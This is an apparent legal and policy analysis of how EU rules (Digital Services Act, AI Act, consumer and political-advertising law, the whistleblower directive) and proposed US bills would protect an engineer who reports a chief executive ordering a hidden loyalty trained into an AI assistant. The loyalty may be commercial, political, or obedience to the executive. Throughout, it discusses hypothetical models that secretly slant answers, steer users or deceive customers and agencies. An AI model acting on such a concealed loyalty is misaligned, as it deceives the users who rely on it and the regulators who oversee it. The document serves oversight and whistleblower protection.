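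On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it was the first AI chatbot designated, and that OpenAI had counted about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web, according to Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*. Claude and the Gemini app do the same, but neither appears to have been designated. Google's and Microsoft's search engines were designated in 2023, so the Act would cover a loyalty in the AI answers they display.

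Services designated under the DSA must assess and mitigate systemic risks from their design, including their algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists risks to fundamental rights, electoral processes and public security among them, and gives ChatGPT until January 2027 to comply. The DSA lists civic discourse alongside electoral processes and includes consumer protection among the fundamental rights, so a hidden loyalty to a commercial interest could also be relevant.

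If a company knows that its assistant slants political answers and omits this from its risk assessment, it has little defence. It could argue that the slant was too slight to matter, but a chief executive who orders a manipulation usually expects it to have an effect. Unlike the AI Act's ban, the DSA also requires an assessment before a company introduces any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. An engineer who knows that the company is about to put a slanted model into a designated service without assessing it may therefore be able to report a breach before the public uses the model.

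The rules on recommender systems, which choose and rank what users see, are narrower. Online platforms must state in their terms the main criteria their systems use, so a social network that secretly set its feed to favour the owner's politics would plainly violate the rule. But the definition of a recommender system refers to systems used by platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Very large search engines must also offer a version of any recommendations that is not based on profiling the user, but this would not help here because a loyalty in the weights affects every user, profiled or not.

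The Commission is willing to object to an algorithm's design as well as to missing paperwork. In November 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's feed leads users into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos. Society for Computers and Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to change the feed, for example by no longer using viewing time to choose videos. The Commission could presumably demand similar changes to an algorithm with a political preference, if it could detect that preference.

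Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has come close to describing the political version. Speaking about a separate investigation into TikTok's role in Romania's 2024 presidential election, he said the Commission wanted to be sure that no technology executive had intervened "because of their own preferences", as Dumitrescu reports in *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*. That case is mainly about bots and disinformation campaigns run by outsiders. The Commission's investigation of how visible Meta makes political content on Facebook and Instagram concerns an owner's own choices. It was still going on at the end of November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

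### The proceedings over Grok

The Commission's case about Grok, xAI's chatbot, is the first major test of how these duties apply to a generative model inside a social network. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, which had built Grok into its platform. Users had been asking Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the Commission will examine whether X assessed the risks properly and whether it submitted a risk assessment before deploying Grok's features.

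The main allegations concern illegal images rather than bias, but a second line of inquiry matters more for hidden loyalties. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* describes how the Commission extended an investigation it began in December 2023 into X's recommender systems to cover X's switch to a system based on Grok. A model that ranks posts for millions of people could favour its owner's politics without generating any text. The Commission has not accused X of this, and Grok's controversial political answers in 2025 raise separate questions of proof.

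In December 2026 the case was still open. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. If the Commission agrees, an AI company could not keep a manipulated model out of its risk reports by treating it as a separate product.

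The engineer should not expect a quick result. By early December the Commission had preliminarily found DSA breaches in 20 cases but had fined only Temu, AliExpress and X, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. X's €120 million fine was partly for misleading blue checkmarks. X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's challenge.

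### Consumer law and the commercial version

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the EU's general law against misleading consumers, and member states have written it into national law. A practice is misleading if it deceives the average consumer, or hides information the consumer needs, and is likely to lead to a purchase or other "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this term broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a case about an advertised laptop that a shop didn't have, it held that even the decision to enter a shop counts. A decision to follow an assistant's link to its owner's product should count too.

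Much of the language of Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act comes from this directive, but the directive doesn't require significant harm. It also expressly forbids traders to mislead consumers about the motives for a commercial practice, or to fail to reveal their commercial intent where it isn't apparent from the context. A user who asks for the best budgeting app doesn't know that the company has trained the assistant to give a particular answer, even if, as the company might argue, everybody knows who owns the assistant. The commercial version is therefore a clear breach even if the company never promised to be impartial, so the engineer's case is simpler than it is under American law.

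The directive also bans search results that don't disclose payments for a better ranking, without any need to prove an effect on consumers. That ban would apply if other companies paid for the assistant's recommendations, but probably not if the owner favoured its own products.

The directive protects only consumers, so the accounting program example fits poorly if the user is buying for a business. A weaker directive on misleading advertising covers traders. The Digital Markets Act may fill the gap for conduct by the largest companies. It forbids designated gatekeepers to rank their own products above rivals' in certain services, including Google's search engine, even if they disclose it.

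The other two versions breach consumer law if they mislead people about the assistant they are paying for. As under American law, the command version almost certainly does, while the political version is more doubtful.

### Political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It covers messages by or for politicians and parties, and any message that is liable and designed to influence an election, a referendum or a legislative process in the EU. Publishers must label these advertisements and name the sponsor. A slanted summary of a tax bill before the German parliament could qualify, but one of a bill before the US Congress could not.

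If a party or donor paid the company to slant its assistant's answers, each slanted answer would clearly be an unlabelled advertisement. During the three months before an election, the company could not lawfully accept such payments from most sponsors outside the EU, even if it labelled the answers as advertising.

The engineer's chief executive, however, is promoting their own politics, and nobody is paying for it. The definition also covers messages produced through "in-house activities", so an unpaid message could still count. But the labelling duties are written for companies that provide advertising as a service, and it is hard to say who the sponsor or customer would be when an owner instructs their own staff. A court would also have to decide whether an answer that a user asked for is an advertisement. The engineer's report would have a reasonable basis, but no regulator appears to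 have tested the argument.

### The three versions under each law

The table assumes that the company has released the model in the EU and concealed the loyalty from both regulators and users. The DSA entries apply only if the model is part of a service the law covers.

| Law | Commercial version | Political version | Command version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a): manipulative AI | Arguable if losses are large | Arguable, but weak | Arguable; depends on the harm |
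| AI Act, Article 50: transparency to users | None | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 53: documentation | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| AI Act, Article 55: systemic risk | None, unless it distorts a whole market | Arguable | Arguable |
| DSA: risk assessment by very large services | Arguable | Clear | Arguable |
| DSA: recommender systems on platforms | Clear | Clear | Arguable |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Clear for consumers, none for business users | Arguable | Clear for consumers, none for business users |
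| Political advertising regulation | None | Clear if someone paid, otherwise arguable | None |

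## Whom does the EU whistleblower directive protect, and since when?

The directive protects almost anyone who learns through their work that an organisation is breaking EU law in one of the directive's listed areas, provided that a member state's law governs their working relationship. Member states had to put it into national law by 17 December 2021, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. An engineer in Dublin or Paris who reports the chief executive's order therefore has strong protection, at least on paper, while an engineer in California has almost none under European law.

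### Who counts as a whistleblower

The directive sets a minimum standard, which each member state implements through its own statute. Article 4 of *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers employees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone working under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who discovered the breach during recruitment.

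A person who rates sample answers for an outsourcing firm in Portugal therefore has the same protection as the developer's own engineers. SB 53 would not give the rater that protection. A non-executive director who found out about the order could also report it and claim protection.

The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. The same protection covers "facilitators", people who help the whistleblower in a work-related context, such as a colleague who explains how the scoring rules changed. Koivula and Koch, in their guide to the directive for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, point out that only individuals can be facilitators, so an organisation that advises whistleblowers doesn't qualify.

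### Which breaches count

The directive covers only reports that concern the EU's financial interests, the rules of its internal market, or one of the EU laws listed in the directive's annex. Those laws fall into ten areas, including product safety, public procurement, consumer protection and privacy.

Several of the listed laws bear on hidden loyalties. They include the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, so the engineer could report the commercial version as deception of consumers even before the AI Act applied. The Digital Markets Act is relevant to a gatekeeper that favours its own products. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, would help with a command model that passes customers' personal data to the chief executive.

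The timing of the report matters less than under SB 53, because the directive also covers attempts to conceal a breach and potential breaches that are "very likely to occur". An engineer who reports the order months before release should qualify if the company clearly intends to sell the model in the EU. Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether the directive covers risks from a model used only inside the company, so an engineer would have a weaker claim if the chief executive wanted a secretly obedient model just for the company's own offices.

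A breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a listed rule without violating its wording. If the company mentioned the loyalty in its technical documentation, but too vaguely for any official to recognise it, the engineer could report that as well.

### The AI Act since August 2026

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Recital 172, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* presents alongside the provision, explains that people who report infringements of the Act should be protected under EU law.

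That sentence took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had recently postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 August as the date when the Act's remaining provisions, except those the Omnibus had postponed, began to apply. Article 87 appears to be one of them, and nothing suggests that the Omnibus changed its wording.

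Until the high-risk duties apply, an engineer who reports an AI system that influences elections would do better to rely on the ban on manipulation or on the documentation rules.

For reports made before August 2026, protection depended on whether the report fell under another law listed in the directive's annex. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is a product safety law. (AIWI is the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch founded to support insiders at AI companies.) The argument has some force, but the annex refers to a particular list of product laws, drawn up in 2019, and the AI Act isn't on it. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the Commission told potential whistleblowers that protection against retaliation would not automatically apply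 to AI Act reports until 2 August 2026.

### The gap for the Digital Services Act

The December 2024 consolidated version of the annex does not include the Digital Services Act (DSA) or the regulation on political advertising. The DSA's omission looks deliberate, or at least hard to explain as an oversight. When legislators adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022, they added it to the annex and included a clause like Article 87, but they did neither for the DSA, which they adopted a few weeks later.

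This matters most for political manipulation, because a slanted model inside a designated search engine breaches the DSA more clearly than it breaches most other laws. The engineer could argue that the breach falls under consumer protection, which the DSA's risk assessments have to consider. That argument would work if the model steered shoppers towards the owner's products, but it is doubtful for a slanted summary of a tax bill.

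A bolder argument relies on the directive's general category of "breaches relating to the internal market". The DSA was adopted under the EU's internal market powers, so a breach of it arguably falls into this category. But so were many other EU laws, and if breaches of all of them counted, the annex would hardly be necessary. A court could easily reject the argument for that reason.

The engineer can avoid the gap more simply by reporting the same facts under the AI Act. A report that the company trained its model to favour a party and left this out of its documentation concerns an infringement that Article 87 covers. A report that mentions only the missing DSA risk assessment may not qualify. The Commission has accepted anonymous tips about DSA breaches through a separate online tool since April 2024, but accepting a tip doesn't give the sender legal protection.

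### A manipulation that breaks no listed law

Some manipulation might fall outside all of these laws. If the company accurately documented a political slant, made no promise of neutrality and offered the model only to businesses, the engineer would have trouble naming an infringement. The directive might still apply, because a mistaken but reasonable belief that the information fell within its scope is enough. If it did not, the engineer would have to rely on national law, which may go further than the directive requires.

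France goes much further. Its whistleblower statute, strengthened in 2022, protects reports of threats or harm to the public interest as well as reports of illegal acts. Secretly slanting the political answers that millions of people receive fits the public-interest category much better than it fits any entry in the annex. Ireland protects reports of a failure to comply with any legal obligation, which would include breaches of the DSA but not a lawful slant.

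Human rights law can also protect whistleblowers. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC who had given a journalist documents about multinational companies' tax arrangements. A Luxembourg court had fined him €1,000. The judges held that the public interest in the information could outweigh the harm to PwC even though the documents didn't reveal anything illegal. The ruling binds states, not private employers, but national courts have to take it into account in dismissal cases.

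### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous, and officials can ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

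AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming reports through the tool about practices that may violate the AI Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Reports about any of the three versions of the order would qualify, including the political slant that broke no rule. But protection from retaliation still depends on the directive, so an engineer could make a report the Commission welcomes and not be legally protected.

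According to Pingen, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the whistleblower within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before passing identifying information to anyone else. These commitments are voluntary because the directive imposes its confidentiality duties on national authorities. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it isn't a neutral judge of them, and it concedes that outsiders cannot verify how well they work.

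Someone who reports to the AI Office qualifies for protection on the same conditions as someone who reports to a national authority, because Article 6(4) applies those conditions to reports made to EU bodies. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool existed, expected the strongest protection to come from national authorities, but nothing in the directive's text supports this.

The office has more power than when it opened the channel, because the Commission can now fine developers. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Omnibus also gave the office exclusive supervision of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, with limited exceptions, and of AI systems inside the largest platforms and search engines. The first group includes assistants that frontier developers build on their own models.

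PPC Land also describes two complaint forms, one for the public and one for businesses that build on someone else's model. Both require a name, and a company accused on the business form may get access to the file. A bank that suspected its supplier's model of serving the interests of the supplier's chief executive would have to complain under its own name, so an anonymous report from an insider may be the only discreet way to alert the office.

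The Commission does not appear to have published any figures on how many people have used the tool or what their reports led to.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice asks signatories to promote a healthy "risk culture". Its examples include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year, making the policy easy to find, and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it.

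The chapter offers these commitments as examples of a broader duty, which weakens them. Earlier drafts had made non-retaliation a separate commitment. An employee can't sue under the Code, and a biased shopping recommendation probably isn't a systemic risk.

They have the advantage of applying wherever the employee works. They cover anyone with information from work for the signatory, so a company that signed would break its commitment by dismissing an engineer in San Francisco for warning the AI Office about a political or command loyalty in a model. The AI Office could hold that against the company when assessing its compliance. Meta didn't sign and has made no such promise.

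### An engineer in California who reports to Brussels

The directive has no clause on territory. Koivula and Koch read it as requiring a professional relationship governed by EU law. AIWI concludes that a California employee can use the AI Office's tool but won't receive EU protection against retaliation.

The EU's rules on employment contracts support that reading. An employer and employee may choose which country's law governs the contract, but the employee keeps the mandatory protections of the country where they usually work. An engineer based in Dublin keeps Irish protection even if the contract specifies California law. An engineer based in San Francisco has European protection only if the contract specifies a member state's law, which would be unusual. A temporary assignment to the Dublin office probably wouldn't change this.

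American law leaves much of the gap open. California's section 1102.5 doesn't cover violations of foreign law, so it doesn't protect a report that mentions only the AI Act. The engineer could also describe the order as deception of American consumers, but it is uncertain whether a European regulator counts as a "government agency" under that section. SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley protect reports to listed recipients, and the AI Office isn't one of them.

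AIWI suggests that some US insiders could gain protection by also reporting to the SEC, through a separate procedure, if the company has misled its shareholders. This protection is limited, because if the company dismissed the engineer for the report to Brussels without knowing about the SEC report, the SEC report would not have contributed to the dismissal. For a Californian, staying anonymous matters more than any of these statutes.

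The United Kingdom left the EU before the directive's deadline, so workers in London rely on British whistleblower law instead. That law covers breaches of foreign legal obligations, so a Google DeepMind engineer could make a protected report to a manager that the company was breaking the AI Act. A direct report to the AI Office would have to meet stricter conditions, because the office isn't on the British list of approved recipients.

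### Remedies and the burden of proof

The directive forbids reprisals including dismissal, demotion, bad references, blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. An employee who goes to court has to show only that they made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the employer acted because of the report, unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds".

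This is a considerable advantage over the American statutes. Under the directive, UBS would have had to justify laying off Trevor Murray before he had to prove that his complaints contributed to the decision. But the directive doesn't require "clear and convincing" proof from the employer, so a company that can document how it chose whom to lay off may succeed more easily than it would in California. An employer that never knew who sent an anonymous report can also easily rebut the presumption.

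Courts must be able to grant interim relief while the case continues, and the employee is entitled to full compensation. The details depend on national law. Koivula and Koch list reinstatement and back pay as remedies, with additional damages in some countries. The AI Office does not pay whistleblowers rewards like the SEC's.

Whistleblowers who reasonably believed that their disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach can also rely on a protected report to have a lawsuit against them dismissed, including one for defamation or disclosure of trade secrets. American statutes generally leave employees exposed to such suits. No employment contract or arbitration agreement can waive these rights. Member states must penalise companies that retaliate or bring vexatious proceedings, as well as people who knowingly report false information.

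However, the directive doesn't affect national rules on classified information or member states' power to protect their security. An engineer who revealed that a command model was deceiving a European intelligence agency might have little protection.

### When the national law falls short

The engineer gets all these rights through national statutes, many of which are defective. All 27 member states had passed one by April 2026, but none was fully compliant, according to EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The Commission had sued several governments for being late, and in March 2025 the Court of Justice ordered five of them to pay, including €34 million from Germany. The Monitor found no enforcement action over the content of the laws.

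The content of the national laws would matter to the engineer. The Commission's July 2024 review, as summarised by JD Supra, found that these laws needed improvement on the breaches they covered, the conditions for protection, the exemptions from liability and the penalties. *Raising the Floor* (April 2026) compares all 27 laws, and the Government Accountability Project announced its results in *New Report Finds EU's Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026). Whistleblowing International Network's *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (2026) identifies persistent gaps in remedies, made worse by weak implementation.

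If the engineer works in a state whose statute protects only reports about a fixed list of laws, and the legislature hasn't added the AI Act, the engineer can't rely on the directive alone against a private employer. The Court of Justice has held since the 1980s that a directive binds governments and doesn't by itself create duties for private employers. The national court must interpret its own law in line with the directive as far as it can, but it can't add laws to a closed list. The engineer might be able to sue the government for failing to implement the directive, but recovering lost salary that way is slow.

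The engineer has a better argument under Article 87, because it is part of a regulation, and regulations apply directly to companies without any national statute. The company would answer that Article 87 only extends the directive, which is still addressed to governments. No court appears to have decided this. Until one does, an engineer in such a state would be safer reporting a breach of consumer or privacy law alongside any breach of the AI Act, because national statutes should have covered those areas since 2021.

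Even a good law may not work well in practice. In mid-2025, when Koivula and Koch wrote, Ireland had not designated an authority to receive whistleblowers' reports about AI, although several American AI companies have their European headquarters there. The Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who takes reports that have no other obvious recipient, could still accept one. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, drew on visits to five countries for its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*. It found clearer laws and stronger reporting channels, but major gaps in how they worked.

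The directive required the Commission to report on its effects by 17 December 2025. The Commission was still collecting answers to a public questionnaire in April 2026, and no final report seems to have appeared by December. The evaluation could lead the Commission to propose adding laws such as the DSA to the annex. Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, also see a risk in reopening the directive because the outcome is far from guaranteed.

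## Would the proposed US federal AI whistleblower bills close the gap?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of the gap. It would protect an engineer in Austin as fully as one in San Francisco, and it would cover some dangers that break no law. It would help most with the command version of the order and least with the political one. However, Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Two broader House proposals on frontier AI offer whistleblowers less, and one of them could remove protection that Californians now have under SB 53.

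### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system "by theft or other means". This does little for the engineer, because a chief executive who secretly commands a model that the company already owns has not acquired it in any ordinary sense. An AI violation is either of the following:

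- a violation of federal law, including regulations, that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI or occurs during it;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct fits one of these descriptions.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it doesn't require the employee to work on safety. The text applies to almost any employer in interstate commerce, although Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes it as a law for people at AI companies. For example, a bank could not lawfully dismiss an analyst for reporting that a supplier's model was secretly serving the supplier's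 chief executive.

The bill protects reports to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the misconduct, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. SB 53, by contrast, leaves it uncertain whether reports to Congress are protected. The bill does not protect reports to journalists.

The bill's definition of an "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. If the company built its rigged assistant into office software, it might argue that the bill doesn't apply. The argument is weak, because the engineer is reporting how the company trained the underlying model, and the bill's definition of artificial intelligence separately includes machine-learning techniques.

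### The three versions as breaches of federal law

The commercial version fits this part of the bill well if the company has promised impartial advice, because deceiving customers can violate federal law, both as a breach of section 5 of the FTC Act and as wire fraud. Federal protection for reporting that kind of deception now depends largely on whether the company is listed or sells to the government. The bill would protect an engineer at a private company in Texas who reported it to a manager.

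The bill would also ease the timing problem. Conspiracy to commit wire fraud is itself a crime, so a violation may have occurred before release if somebody has agreed to carry out the order. If nobody has agreed yet, the engineer's claim is weaker, because the bill does not expressly cover violations that are only about to happen.

The command version would probably break the same laws, because the company misled its customers about who controls the product. If the model also entered customers' systems or took their data without permission, the engineer could cite the federal computer-crime statute.

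The political version remains the most doubtful because the bill protects people who report breaches of federal law but doesn't create a new rule against slanted answers. The engineer would have a reasonable case if the company had promised neutrality or had certified to a federal agency that the model was neutral. If the company had promised nothing, the engineer would have to rely on the FTC's unfinished policy on AI accuracy to show that it was reasonable to believe the company had broken federal law.

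### Is an order a "failure to appropriately respond"?

For dangers that break no law, the bill uses nearly the same standard that has applied to federal employees for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), which concerned a police chief who had warned that her force was understaffed, a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely and how serious the harm is, and how soon it may happen. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up.

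This makes the command version much easier to report than it is under SB 53, because the engineer needn't estimate deaths or billions of dollars in losses. A model that hides faults in a hospital's records or withholds intelligence from a defence agency would qualify. It would be harder to call a model a specific danger if it had no set task and only waited for the chief executive's instructions. The political version would qualify only in unusual cases, such as slanted analysis for military planners, and the commercial version only where bad advice could injure someone.

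The engineer must also reasonably believe that somebody failed to respond appropriately to the danger. This wording seems to describe a company that discovers a hazard and neglects it, but here the chief executive is deliberately creating one, so the company could argue that it had not failed to respond to anything. A court would probably reject that argument, because deliberately creating a danger and hiding it is not an appropriate response to it, and because the bill would otherwise protect reports of carelessness but not of malice.

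Timing is a more serious difficulty. The clause covers dangers that the development of AI "may" pose, so the model needn't exist yet. But if the engineer writes to a senator an hour after receiving the order, the company can say that it had no chance to respond. The engineer would have a clearer case if the board had already ignored an objection. The clause therefore gives people a reason to warn the company first, which is risky when the company's leader gave the order.

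In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete its wording about an appropriate response. They argue that the phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, that a whistleblower would have to show both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that a company could cite any cosmetic measure as a defence. For example, a board might ask the chief executive's deputy to review the training plan, then call that an appropriate response.

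They somewhat overstate the burden, because the engineer would need only reasonable grounds to think the response inadequate, not proof. But they are right that courts would need years to settle what "appropriately" means. A defender could say the clause stops employees from reporting hazards that the company is already handling competently, but the federal employees' statute has worked without such a clause.

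### How an employee would enforce the law

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a jury in federal court. The bill uses the procedure and burden of proof from the aviation whistleblower law, so each side would have to prove the same things as under SB 53.

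A lawsuit may be possible for years after the retaliation, but the bill sets no deadline for the Labor Department complaint that must come first. The aviation statute allows only 90 days, half the time allowed under Sarbanes-Oxley. That limit probably carries over, so an engineer who relied on a longer period could lose the claim before reaching court.

An employee who wins their case would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the employee into arbitration first. SB 53 doesn't prevent forced arbitration, so the federal bill would also clearly improve protection for covered employees in California.

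### Amendments that critics have proposed

The bill protects reporting but not refusal, which is its most relevant omission for the engineer. If the engineer declines to train the model and tells a manager why, the explanation is a protected report, but the refusal isn't. The company could then claim that it dismissed the engineer for insubordination and would have done so even without the report. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who refuses an order that they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state law on AI. That would protect the engineer better than California's section 1102.5, which covers a refusal only if the refused act is actually illegal.

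They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. This would add little protection for someone reporting consumer deception, which federal law already prohibits. It would matter more if the chief executive's order broke the safety framework that SB 53 requires, because that breach alone would not count as an AI violation under the bill as written.

The bill also leaves a gap for outside evaluators. A researcher at a testing organisation may discover a hidden loyalty before release, but is usually not employed by the developer. The bill would bar the testing organisation, but not the developer, from retaliating against the researcher. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone whose access to a non-public AI system comes from a written agreement. This change could also help people who rate sample answers for an outsourcing firm, since the bill protects them only against retaliation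 by that firm.

The prospect of losing money may deter whistleblowers more than any of these gaps. According to Sayidali and colleagues, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in equity. The bill doubles "back pay" but doesn't specify whether that includes unvested shares, and courts have not settled the question. Gitau and colleagues propose explicitly including equity in the remedy and adding a fine of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation.

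Their other proposals include a ban on agreements that discourage reports, protection for employees whose visas depend on the company, and conditional protection for going public. They would also presume retaliation if the employer acted against the employee within 90 days of the report, as California does, though a company could avoid that presumption by waiting longer.

Gitau and colleagues also ask for court orders that keep an employee in the job while the case continues, but the bill may be stronger on this point than they suggest. The aviation procedure lets the Labor Department order reinstatement after a preliminary finding, and the employer's objections do not suspend the order. An explicit rule would still be useful because courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders.

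In its general guide to designing these laws, LawAI recommends a reporting office or hotline with experience of handling sensitive AI information. Grassley's bill doesn't create one. It refers to the "appropriate regulatory official", but no official is obviously appropriate for a report about a model's political loyalty. LawAI also points out that federal trade-secret law gives immunity only to people who report a suspected violation of law. The bill adds no immunity for reports of lawful dangers, so even if a company couldn't fire the engineer, it might still be able to sue over the information disclosed.

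### Two broader proposals and their effect on state law

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed the same protections in an amendment (S.Amdt. 6115) to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment nearly identical to the original bill. They say it adds contractors, but the original already covers independent contractors.

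Two House proposals by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would regulate frontier AI more generally. The table compares them, as first published, with Grassley's bill.

| Proposal | Reports it would protect | Companies with safety duties | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (May 2025) | Breaches of federal law, inadequate responses to danger, security lapses | None; the retaliation ban covers almost all employers | None stated |
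| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Breaches of federal AI law | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, with more duties above $500 million | Suspends laws on AI model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | None listed in the official summary | Frontier developers, with more duties for those that earn and spend more | Bars new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |

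The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Trahan's office, describes a ban on retaliation against employees and contractors who report a violation of "federal AI law". If that means only statutes written for AI, the engineer could not rely on laws against consumer deception or wire fraud. But the section has the same heading as the corresponding part of Grassley's bill and lists very similar remedies, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft took its whistleblower provisions from existing bipartisan bills. The draft may therefore keep Grassley's broader wording on violations. The summary mentions no protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

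That omission matters because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would stop states from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models, and SB 53 is among the laws it would affect most. General laws would survive, including section 1102.5 and the statutes on consumer deception. The engineer could argue that SB 53's whistleblower sections also survive because they regulate employment, not model development. If a court disagreed, Californians would lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and the draft might not replace it. Someone who reported a command loyalty would then be worse off than they are today.

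The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, adopted the draft's safety rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no whistleblower protections. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, so it has the same difficulty covering commercial and political loyalties.

The FRONTIER Act would nevertheless give the engineer more to report. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly independent audit. The framework would have to cover the protection of unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, and the company would have to report any such modification as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. If the chief executive bypassed the company's approval procedure to have a loyalty trained in, the engineer could plausibly report a federal violation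 in any of the three versions. But the two bills would work much better together than alone, because without Grassley's bill an engineer in Texas would still have little protection against being fired for reporting the violation.

The FRONTIER Act would also displace less state law than the earlier draft. It would displace state duties in three areas, none of which is protection from retaliation, so SB 53's whistleblower sections would probably survive. They would be less useful if California's transparency rules no longer applied, because reporting a breach of those rules is the easier of the two ways to qualify for protection.

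Trahan has since become more willing to preserve state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November her office published a summary of a revised bill, though she had not released the full text. The bill would use "floor preemption", which keeps state laws in force if they protect the public more strongly than the federal law. SB 53's whistleblower sections would then have a strong claim to remain in force, though someone would still have to decide which state rules count as more protective.

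Supporters of a uniform national rule argue that conflicting state laws are costly. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association called for a harmonised national approach at a panel in December and warned that the burden falls hardest on smaller businesses. This objection is reasonable when applied to 50 different formats for safety reports, but much weaker when applied to whistleblower protection, because a company can comply with the strictest state's rule everywhere by not retaliating against anyone.

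In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year suspension, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

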